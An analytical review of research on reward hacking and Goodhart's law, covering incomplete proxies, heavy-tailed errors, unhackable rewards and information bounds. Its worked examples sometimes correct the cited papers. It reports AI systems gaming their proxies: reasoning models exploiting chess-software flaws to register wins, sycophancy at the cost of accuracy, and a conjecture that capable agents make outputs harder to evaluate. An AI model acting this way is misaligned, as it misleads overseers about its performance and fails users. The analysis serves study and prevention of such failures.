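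One addition to the 1991 theory is a *distortion index*, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the principal's. Employers can rarely tell exactly how each kind of effort affects a performance measure. But when a trained model scores an AI system's outputs, engineers can often calculate how each dimension affects the score. Wang and Huang use the index to explain sycophancy, where a system sacrifices accuracy to please users because its evaluation gives too much weight to their satisfaction.

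In their rules for reading the index, however, they wrongly claim that a covered dimension gets too little effort whenever r is below w. If the department sets r to 0.5 for papers and λ is 0.5, the paper count is 8.32, still above the best level of 7.07. With a fixed budget, a dimension's index matters only relative to the others. The dimension with the highest index never gets too little effort and the one with the lowest never gets too much, but the index alone does not determine whether the dimensions in between get too much or too little. Engineers also need the principal's weights to calculate the index.

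Proposition 2 concerns systems that use many tools and has no counterpart in the 1991 paper. Under a fifth axiom, the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools, since each pair can interact in ways that need checking. If each tool and each pair adds one dimension, and the evaluation covers five dimensions per tool, it covers 50 of 55 dimensions with 10 tools but only 500 of 5,050 with 100 tools. The share covered tends to zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

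Distortion need not grow as well, even in Wang and Huang's own model, though they conclude that it must. By our calculation, with equal weights, λ at 0.5 and quality again the square root of effort, the loss rises as coverage falls, reaching 5.7 per cent of the best achievable value when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions, then shrinks to 0.05 per cent when it covers one in 1,000. This is because the few covered dimensions soon run into diminishing returns, and the agent divides the rest of its effort as the principal would like. Their conclusion does hold for a pure maximiser, which loses 68 per cent of the achievable value at 10 per cent coverage and more as coverage falls further.

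In a further corollary, Wang and Huang describe better coverage and a lower λ as complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. They give an intuition for this but no proof, and the inequality they state would make the two substitutes.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will begin spending resources on making its outputs harder to evaluate, so a more capable agent could leave the principal worse off. Holmstrom and Milgrom had already allowed for agents who manipulate the measure, but not for a threshold at which they start. Wang and Huang have only a partial argument for the threshold and report no experiments. They propose testing Proposition 2 by giving the same base model progressively more tools and measuring its quality on dimensions that the evaluation omits.

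## Which forms of Goodhart's law does the model explain?

The incomplete-proxy model explains one route to Goodhart's law, in which optimising the rewarded attributes diverts resources from the unmentioned ones. It best fits the variant called extremal Goodhart. Other mathematical work models the proxy as the goal plus an error. In that model, the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur and whether they are linked to the goal.

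### From monetary policy to a general adage

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes Goodhart's 1975 remark that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that inflation follows the growth of some measure of money, then find that the link weakens once it tries to control that measure. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

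Both versions are about a measure becoming less informative, not about harm to the goal, and a measure can become less informative without harming the goal. For example, among options that have already passed a strict test, the test score may no longer separate the better from the worse, even though all of them are far better than average.

### Four variants

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified four mechanisms behind the law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise them.

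*Regressional Goodhart* occurs when the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players may be better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best, because skill matters too. This seems the easiest variant to deal with, since a selector who knows how loosely height predicts ability can use Bayes' rule to discount it. Discounting corrects the selector's expectations, but it changes the choice only if height predicts ability less reliably for some candidates than for others.

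*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation leads outside the range in which the proxy correlated with the goal. Even if staff who publish four papers a year do better research than those who publish two, someone who publishes sixty may not do better still. This variant is harder to anticipate, because the behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger and this change does not show up in typical cases.

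In *causal Goodhart*, the proxy and the goal correlate, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of the length of a language model's answers. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good, but selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

*Adversarial Goodhart* occurs when someone games the proxy, as when academics agree to cite one another's papers. A trained AI system could also manipulate its own score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its experiments were unlikely to capture this because the models were not powerful enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reports that more recent reasoning models, when told to beat a chess engine, have often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

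### Where the incomplete proxy fits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite this taxonomy as related work but don't say which variant their model fits. The model gives each attribute in the proxy an exact value, without noise, so the loss is not regressional. It is not adversarial either, because the agent gains nothing from the principal's loss. Causal Goodhart does not fit a proxy that only omits attributes, because the attributes it includes are valuable in themselves. For example, more ad revenue raises true utility, other things equal.

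The remaining form is extremal Goodhart. In the recommendation example, true utility rose with the proxy until the proxy reached 10, then fell. Designers who had seen only proxy scores below 10 would have thought the proxy was reliable.

The model fits extremal Goodhart only loosely, because the loss can begin well before any extreme. When the designers rewarded diversity and well-being, true utility fell from the start. Extremal Goodhart also does not explain why the relationship between the proxy and true utility changes, whereas in the incomplete-proxy model competition for resources causes the change.

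### The proxy as goal plus error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang start from a large set of options, such as research papers, strategic plans or settings of a neural network. Each option has a true score G, the goal, and a measured score M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error. Optimising M means keeping only the options whose measured score is above some threshold, and a higher threshold means stronger optimisation. This process selects from a fixed set of options, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent changes the world.

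Suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variances a and b.

1. The variance of M is a + b. Its covariance with G is a, because the error is unrelated to the goal.
2. Let k = a/(a + b). The covariance of the remainder G − kM with M is a − k(a + b), which is 0.
3. G and M are jointly normal, so zero covariance makes the remainder independent of M. Its expected value is therefore 0 at every score.
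4. The expected goal at a score of m is therefore km, a fixed fraction of the score.

If the goal and the error have equal variance, k is one half. An option that scores 4 has an expected goal of 2, and one that scores 8 has an expected goal of 4. High scores overstate the expected goal, which is regressional Goodhart, but stricter selection always raises it.

The measure nevertheless becomes less informative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between M and G among the selected options falls to zero as the threshold rises, though extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a quarter of the goal's, we calculate that the correlation is 0.97 in the whole population and still about 0.70 among the top one in 3,000. The correlation falls because the selected options all have similar scores, while G still varies as much as before among options with the same score. Majka and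 El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign".

### How a heavy-tailed error removes the gain

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Very large errors are still rare, but when the sum of a goal and a heavy-tailed error is very large, the most likely explanation is a very large error.

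In a small example of our own, half of the options are good, with a goal of 1, and half are bad, with a goal of 0. A good option passes a threshold t if its error exceeds t − 1, and a bad one passes if its error exceeds t. How much selection favours good options therefore depends on how much likelier an error above t − 1 is than an error above t. The table compares a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential error that exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, and a power-law error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ (for x above 1).

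| Score required | Good options selected, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Above 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| Above 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| Above 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| Above 100 | Almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

With a power-law error, an error above 99 is only 3 per cent more likely than one above 100, so a score above 100 is almost no evidence that the option is good. Selecting for higher scores raises the expected value of the goal at first, but as selection gets stronger, the gain shrinks until the expected value is back near its average.

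El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets stronger, the expected goal levels off if the error is exponential. With a power-law error, it rises, then falls sharply back to its average without selection. During the fall, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the selected options. As a rough guide for thick-tailed errors, they suggest that if the overall correlation is 0.9, keeping less than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. By the same guide, selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

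This guide depends on the goal as well as the error. If both follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation among the selected options approaches 1, because the highest scores come from options that really are exceptional. If the error has the thicker tail, the correlation turns negative, though perhaps only under very strict selection. In one example, the correlation turns negative only when selection is stricter than about one in four million, while the guide would put the limit at one in 256.

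Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give more general conditions for independent errors. The expected goal returns to its average if:

- the goal has a finite average,
- the error is *subexponential*, which means that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high level,
- and the goal's tail is thinner than the error's by a factor that grows faster than the threshold itself.

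In contrast, the expected goal rises without limit if the goal has a finite average but no upper bound, and if the probability of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with that of an error above t as t grows. Normal errors meet the second condition, but exponential errors do not because the ratio of the two probabilities is the same at every t.

These conditions also help with a puzzle El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open. When they simulated a log-normal error with a goal between 0 and 1, the goal's expected value rose, fell and then rose again to a new high, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. A log-normal error is subexponential, so under Kwa and colleagues' theorem the goal's expected value must eventually return to its average, even if the second rise is real.

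### When the expected goal falls below its average

An error that is independent of the goal can remove the whole gain from selection, but it cannot make the selected options worse on average than options chosen at random. An option with a higher goal value needs a smaller error to pass the threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as an option with a lower value. This holds however heavy the tails of the distributions are. Selection can therefore push the expected goal value below the population average only if the error is related to the goal.

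El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example of such a link, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail for worse options. As the threshold rises, the options with the thickest tails dominate the selection, and the expected value of the goal among the selected options falls without limit. A principal who checked only the error's average and variance would not detect the problem.

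In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal cannot be negative and averages 1, and large errors tend to occur when the goal is small. Selection drives the expected goal towards 0, and it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. At a threshold of 100, the expected goal is about one ten-thousandth in one version and about one millionth in another with a thinner tail. The thickness of the tail therefore does not determine how bad the outcome is when the error depends on the goal.

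The error does not need a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues describe a normally distributed goal with mean 0 and variance 1. Options with a goal between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all others have no error. Almost all very high scores then come from options in that range. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the expected goal at 0, but by our calculation it is 1, because options near the top of the range are the most likely to reach a high score. Their point stands, since the expected goal no longer rises without limit. If the options with errors were instead those with a goal between −3 and −1, the limit would be −1, which is below the average.

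An incomplete proxy also produces an error that depends on the goal. If true utility is x + y and the proxy is x, the error is x − (x + y) = −y, which is the omitted attribute with its sign reversed. Kwa and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model as an example of a trade-off between error and utility.

For example, suppose x and y are normally distributed and measured as differences from their averages. Let x have a variance of 1 and y a variance of 4, with a covariance of −1.5 because they compete for resources. Each extra point of x then comes with an average loss of 1.5 points of y, so true utility falls by half a point on average. Expected utility therefore falls without limit as selection on x gets stricter, even though normal distributions have thin tails.

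Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for normal variables gives the same answer. If a and b are the variances of the goal and the error, and c is their covariance, the expected goal is about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the threshold. Here a is 2, b is 4 and c is −2.5, so the fraction is −0.5. They conclude that dependence between the goal and the error does not change the nature of the outcome when both tails are thin, but they assume that the goal varies more than the error. That assumption guarantees a positive fraction, and an incomplete proxy can break it.

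Conditions on the error's tails therefore cannot, on their own, show that an incomplete proxy is safe. In the department example, originality ranges from 0 to 10, so the error in the paper count is always between −10 and 0. Because the error is bounded, its tails are as thin as possible, yet full optimisation still takes true utility well below its peak.

A proxy can also fail badly without omitting anything. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose measure underestimates how far people get hooked on what they have already seen. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. But the algorithm that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the algorithm that did best on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe this simple model as suggestive rather than compelling.

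### Strong, weak and benign

Researchers use the same names for different outcomes.

| Name | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not used | The correlation falls to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | The correlation is near zero, so further optimisation is useless | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The correlation is negative, so further optimisation does harm | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

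A bounded goal with an independent power-law error is therefore a case of strong Goodhart's law under the 2024 definition, because the goal's expected value falls for a while. Under the 2025 definition it is a weak case, because the expected value falls only to the goal's average. Kwa and colleagues call this return to the average "catastrophic", but Maier and colleagues use that word only for a goal that falls without limit.

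Maier and colleagues argue that the strong case, in the 2024 sense, is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They say the error would need a thinner tail than the goal to avoid this, and they think that unlikely because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. But having many dimensions does not by itself make a tail thick, since the sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, which has thin tails. Their argument is more convincing if the omitted dimensions compete with the rewarded ones, because the error then depends on the goal and can do harm however thin its tail is.

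They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal or measure the error's tail. This seems right, but the same ignorance makes it hard to know which case is the default. Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, and found that the scores were broadly consistent with thin tails. They suspect that optimising such scores can still make outputs worse because error and utility are dependent.

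### Correlated proxies and why the correlation disappears

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. The paper calls this behaviour the *base policy*, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Examples include ordinary human driving and a language model before training on the proxy reward. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward, over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, is r, where r is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy achieves.

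For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together under typical human driving. The definition allows them to diverge by any amount in situations that human drivers rarely or never produce. It excludes a reward that is the opposite of the true one, since a bad result from optimising that reward would not be a case of hacking a sensible proxy. The base policy also sets the threshold for harm, so a mediocre result does not count as hacking if it is still better than the base policy's result. Neth's actual proxy loss uses a similar benchmark, the starting state.

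Whether an incomplete proxy counts as correlated depends on the base policy. On the recommendation system's best path, true utility peaks at a proxy score of 10. Ad revenue and engagement quality are therefore a correlated proxy if the platform's usual rankings score below 10, but not if they score above it.

Under Theorem 1, fully optimising a proxy drives the attributes it omits to their minimum values. Neth suggests that this can explain why correlations disappear under optimisation pressure. He does not add probabilities to the model, but an example with invented numbers shows how the explanation could work. Three departments care only about the quality of their papers, and each has a score for quality and one for citations. The squares of a department's two scores can add up to no more than its staff time, which is 50 units for the first department, 100 for the second and 200 for the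 third. If each department divides its time equally, they score 5, 7.07 and 10 on both measures, so citations correlate perfectly with quality.

Now the university rewards citations alone. Under full optimisation, the citation scores rise to 7.07, 10 and 14.14, while quality falls to 0 in all three departments. Citations still show which department has the most staff time, but they carry no information about quality, which no longer varies. Goodhart described this kind of collapse in a statistical regularity. If the departments had equal staff time but responded to the reward to different degrees, the correlation between citations and quality would turn negative.

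The original correlation had a common cause, staff time, so this is also a case of causal Goodhart. But competition for that time makes the result worse than in the language model example. Making an answer longer need not lower its quality, so selecting for length may leave quality unchanged.

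## Does a fuller specification of the objective remove the danger?

Adding an omitted attribute to the proxy can prevent most of the harm, depending on the weight the attribute gets. In the happiness and beauty example, true utility is x + y and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Suppose beauty cannot fall below −10 and the principal rewards wx + y, which counts happiness w times as heavily as beauty. The agent stops when 2ˣ is w times 2ʸ, because no further trade between the two then raises the proxy.

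| Weight on happiness relative to beauty | Final happiness | Final beauty | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 100 | 4.31 | −2.34 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 4.32 | −5.65 | −1.32 |
| Beauty omitted | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

A principal who gives beauty only a tenth of its proper weight still gets about three-quarters of the best possible utility. The floor also no longer matters, because with a weight of 10 the agent stops at a beauty of 0.86 however low beauty could fall. But the weight has to be roughly right, since each further tenfold error lowers utility by about 3 units.

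### The worst proxy that mentions every attribute

Cross and colleagues call a proxy a *tradeoff proxy* if it is continuous and strictly increases with every attribute in true utility. Such a proxy need not be a weighted sum, but it can differ from true utility only in the rate at which it trades one attribute for another.

A proxy is η-catastrophic if optimising it without limit takes expected true utility to η or below. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, some tradeoff proxy is η-catastrophic exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier has a true utility of η or less. An agent that fully optimises a tradeoff proxy ends on the frontier, because anywhere else it could raise one attribute without lowering another. So if every state on the frontier is worth more than η, the principal ends up with more than η. Conversely, for any state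 on the frontier, they construct an increasing function that has its only maximum there.

In one example, a restaurant gives an agent a budget for ingredients and rewards it for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients please the customers but leave money for fewer meals. The frontier includes the point where the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction has disappeared, so some proxy that rewards both attributes leads there instead of to the compromise an owner might expect.

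An agent rewarded for satisfaction can still end with none, as the department example shows. Its frontier is a quarter circle from 10 for papers and 0 for originality to 0 for papers and 10 for originality, and true utility is lowest at the two ends, where it is 10. Suppose the department rewards the paper count plus one-fortieth of the square of originality. For a given paper count, more originality raises this proxy. But the first point of originality adds only 0.025 to the proxy while lowering the paper count by 0.05, and further points never make up the loss. The agent ends with 10 for papers and no originality, just as it would if the proxy had omitted originality.

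A complete proxy can be worse than an incomplete one. If the recommendation system's designers reward all four attributes but weight ad revenue 100 times as heavily as each of the others, true utility ends at about 10.30. It ends at 14.14 if they reward only ad revenue and engagement quality, weighted equally.

Utility can reach its lowest possible value only if some feasible state is on the frontier and no other feasible state is at least as low as it on every attribute. Two corners of a suitably tilted rhombus have this property, but Cross and colleagues do not consider such regions natural. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model with finite floors, the state with every attribute at its floor is feasible and worse than all the others, so a tradeoff proxy never leads to that state unless it is the only feasible one.

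### Testing a proxy on a sample of states

Designers could also ignore attributes and check whether the proxy agrees with people's judgements of whole states. Cross and colleagues first consider a world with a finite number of states, where people and the agent each give every state a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that their values differ in at most a certain share of the states.

Suppose that people don't value all states equally and give none the maximum value of 1. A catastrophic proxy can then pass the test if the test permits even one disagreement. The proxy matches people's values everywhere except in the worst state, which it values at 1. For example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the setting that sends both trains straight on at 0.9, the settings that make one train turn at 0.7 and 0.4, and the setting that makes the trains crash at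 0. A proxy could agree on the first three and value the crash at 1. To exclude this proxy, the test would have to permit disagreement on fewer than one in four settings. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so the permitted rate would have to be below one in a million.

If people regard some states as perfect and use at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy also has to rate every perfect state as less than perfect, which takes more disagreements. This is only partly reassuring, because the definition of catastrophic excludes some dangerous proxies. If a proxy gives a value of 1 to both a perfect state and a crash, it doesn't count as catastrophic because some agents would choose the perfect state, but others would choose the crash.

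In a continuous world, where a state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass a test that limits how often the proxy and people's values differ by more than some tolerance on randomly drawn states. Cross and colleagues prove this for every tolerance and permitted frequency above zero. They construct a proxy that stays close to people's values except for a narrow spike at the state people value least. If the spike covers one hundred-thousandth of the states, a test of 1,000 random states will miss it 99 per cent of the time, but a strong enough optimiser will still end up at the spike's tip.

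Limiting the proxy's error in every state would limit the principal's loss. If the proxy is never wrong by more than α, it overrates the agent's final state by at most α and underrates the best state by at most α, so the principal loses at most 2α compared with the best state. But designers cannot confirm such a limit by testing a sample of states, because the error may be much larger in a state they didn't test.

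These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues emphasise this and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people's values. To estimate the risk, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each proxy. Machine learning seems to produce simple functions more often, but how probable this makes a particular function depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. A suitable choice of language can make that probability as large or as small as one likes.

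### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

The results so far concern the state that maximises the proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard that covers every step towards that state. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if some switch from one policy to another raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, and *unhackable* if no switch does. An unhackable proxy may still rate two policies equally when the principal prefers one of them.

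In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner together, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because any increase in the proxy reward is worth at least 1 to the owner, and leaving the kitchen uncleaned loses at most 1.

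A proxy with the wrong weights can also be harmless. If cleaning the three rooms is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, with the kitchen worth 2, a proxy that counts them equally never reverses the owner's preferences. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy reverses one of them, because it ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5 together.

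But these safe cases disappear if the robot can randomise its actions. With the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with a probability of 0.9 earns 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward. The attic-only policy therefore scores higher on the proxy, although it is worse for the owner.

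The same thing happens with almost any pair of rewards. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither gives all policies the same expected reward.

1. Some policy is best under both. To find it, take the policy with the highest true reward and, if several tie, the one among them with the highest proxy reward. Any policy with a still higher proxy reward would have a lower true reward, which would make the rewards hackable. Similarly, some policy is worst under both.
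2. Mix the two by following the best policy with probability q and the worst with probability 1 − q. As q rises from 0 to 1, both expected rewards rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.
3. Take any other policy. Its true reward equals that of the mixture at some q = a, and its proxy reward equals that of the mixture at some q = b.
4. If a is less than b, a mixture with q halfway between them has a higher true reward than this policy but a lower proxy reward, so the rewards are hackable. If a is greater than b, the reverse holds, with the same result. So a must equal b.
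5. Every policy therefore has the same position on both scales, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Over all stochastic policies, an unhackable pair must therefore include a constant reward or consist of two rewards that rank all policies in the same order, such as a reward and its double. Skalse and colleagues mention only the constant case in their abstract, but their formal result allows both. Neither case helps the designer, because a constant proxy gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another, and a proxy that ranks policies in the same order as the true reward is already a full specification.

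The mixture in this argument randomises only once, at the start. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that randomise separately at each step. The result also holds when only policies within a fixed margin of the best are considered, so designers cannot avoid the problem by ignoring policies that score badly.

Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies do exist when the agent has only a finite set of policies, because the mixtures are then unavailable. The set is finite if the agent never randomises and the environment has finitely many states and actions. Gradually changing the true reward until it reverses some preference must first produce a tie, and a reward with that tie is an unhackable proxy. They state the result for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, but it fails for a set of exactly two, because a proxy that distinguishes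 between them must either agree with the true reward or reverse it.

Even when the set of policies is finite, a proxy may have little room to simplify the true reward. An environment with two states and two actions has four policies that never randomise, which form six pairs. If the true reward ranks all four differently, a proxy can treat only two of these pairs as equal without reversing a preference, and if it treats both as equal, it gives all four policies the same value.

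Unhackability is such a strict standard that failing it proves little about a particular system. A proxy fails if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, including a pair the agent would never meet during training. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead. That would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, but the mismatch hardly makes the proxy dangerous. They point out that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which is less strict because it judges a proxy only by its best policy.

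Skalse and colleagues cover far more proxies than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and do not assume a shared resource, but their conclusion is weaker. They show that some improvement in the proxy would make things worse, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 guarantees a loss on every path that maximises the proxy.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a lower bound, in bits, on how much designers would have to specify. The true reward, which the agent does not know in advance, gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent builds its proxy from information the designers send about this reward, for example by choosing between pairs of outcomes. The *mutual information* between the true reward and the proxy measures how much the proxy reveals about what the designers want. It cannot exceed the number of bits the designers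 send.

The bound depends on three quantities:

- The *baseline* describes what happens when a capable agent optimises an objective that has nothing to do with the designers' wishes. It is the average true reward in that case plus half the standard deviation.
- The *threshold* is the average true reward below which the result counts as catastrophic. It lies between the baseline and the best average reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designers' wishes.
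- The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that understands its environment could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. The bound uses the figure for the most attainable outcome.

If v is the threshold, b the baseline and p the attainability, a proxy that is safe to maximise must carry at least d/p bits, where

d = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))

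With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, d is 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.33. If the attainability is one in a million, the proxy must carry about 2.3 million bits.

A special case shows why low attainability makes the task harder. Suppose that 1 per cent of outcomes are safe and worth 1, while the rest are worth 0. The environment randomly divides the outcomes into a million groups and lets the agent reach only one, but the designers don't know which. The agent chooses the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. To make that outcome safe half the time, the designers need a proxy that ranks outcomes well in all the groups. Raising the chance of a safe choice from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes an average of at least 2.33 bits per group.

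The 2.3 million bits would fit in a file of about 290 kilobytes, but the designers would have to make at least 2.3 million choices between two outcomes to supply them. Each choice conveys at most one bit about the designers' wishes, however long the descriptions of the outcomes are. In general, a dataset of N choices falls short of the bound if the attainability is below 2.33/N.

| Choices in the dataset | Attainability below which the dataset is too small |
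|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 430,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 430 million |

These limits are not extreme if an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, because any one such record is very unlikely. Developers can also use other evidence, such as human writing, but only the part that reveals what the designers want counts towards the bound.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests much larger numbers for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might need to describe millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones are unattainable. But with a threshold of 0.5, d alone reaches one terabyte only if the baseline is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Cutting the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises d only from 2.33 to about 9. The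 terabyte estimate therefore requires that almost no random outcome has any value.

The bound also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one blackout is bad would then tell the agent nothing about whether another is bad, so the designers would have to give information about each outcome separately. The bound depends almost entirely on this assumption, because if the true reward were one of 1,024 functions that the agent already knew, ten bits would identify it exactly, however low the attainability.

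The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward within each group and independent rewards across groups. The bound now depends on the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. The paper argues that this chance may be as small as before, but it assumes that when one outcome in a group is out of reach, so are all the others. That is plausible for groups of nearly identical records, but a broad group, such as all the futures in which an electricity grid keeps running safely, would seldom be completely out of reach. With an attainability of 0.5, the bound falls to less than 5 bits.

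So the bound depends on the claim that people's preferences do not generalise across broad groups of outcomes. It also applies only to agents that fully maximise the proxy. The same paper proves that even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent's optimisation is limited enough.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

More data does not help if the designers misinterpret it. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If an assistant wrongly assumes she prefers the taste, it will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a slight reward for a means to an end can lead to the worst possible result.

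The example has three states. The agent starts in a common state, which has a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε and reaches the means, which has a reward of −1. From there, it can either stay indefinitely or move on to the goal, which has a reward of M, and then return to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. The best policy is always to move on, which takes an average of 102 steps per round trip and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the means a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. On this proxy, always moving on earns 105 per round trip, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. An agent that optimises the proxy therefore stays at the means, where the true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

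The damage depends on how hard it is to return to the goal. If ε is 0.1, a round trip takes 12 steps, so moving on earns 8.75 in proxy reward per step and the agent behaves as intended. In this example, a proxy that gives the means a twentieth of the goal's reward does this damage only if ε is below 1/19.

In general, the error comes from confusing a state's reward with its *value*, the future reward expected from being there. Marklund and colleagues consider proxies that equal (1 − β) times the reward plus β times the value. They prove that any fixed β above 0 leads to the worst result in their example if M is large enough and ε is small enough. When M is 100 and ε is 0.01, we calculate that a β just over 0.02 is enough.

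Common methods of learning a reward from human choices can produce this error. People who compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but the usual method assumes that they judged only the rewards earned within the clips. Marklund and colleagues find that when each clip shows a single step and both clips start from the same state, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, even with unlimited data. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

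Video games provide some evidence of this. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to get a key, the agent stayed on the top rung. Reaching the rung was a means to the key, but the agent was rewarded just for being there.

Rewarding a means to a goal is not always harmful. Designers often do it to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add such rewards without changing the ranking of policies. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state example, and they expect their definition of the error to be too restrictive for real settings.

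They suggest that a similar problem could arise with an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. A reward function learned from their transcripts might value each short success for its own sake. Since a cured patient stops coming, the system would get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. A provider who noticed this could stop rewarding that exercise, but the system might then keep repeating another intermediate step that the proxy still rewarded.

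## Do trained AI systems get worse when their proxy is optimised further?

Further optimising a proxy often makes trained AI systems worse at what their designers want, but in many experiments it does not. When performance does get worse, few experiments show the cause Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, in which improving a rewarded attribute takes resources from an omitted one.

### What would count as a match

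An experiment matches the model if the proxy rises, a named attribute missing from the proxy falls, and the two compete for a limited resource, such as time, money or screen space.

Competition is the hardest of these to show. Experimenters could test for it by preventing the agent from lowering the omitted attribute and measuring how much proxy score it loses. In the recommendation example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 each would limit ad revenue and engagement quality to 1 each, so the proxy would reach only 2 instead of 14.14. If the proxy could rise just as high with the omitted attribute protected, the two would not be competing, and the fall would need another explanation.

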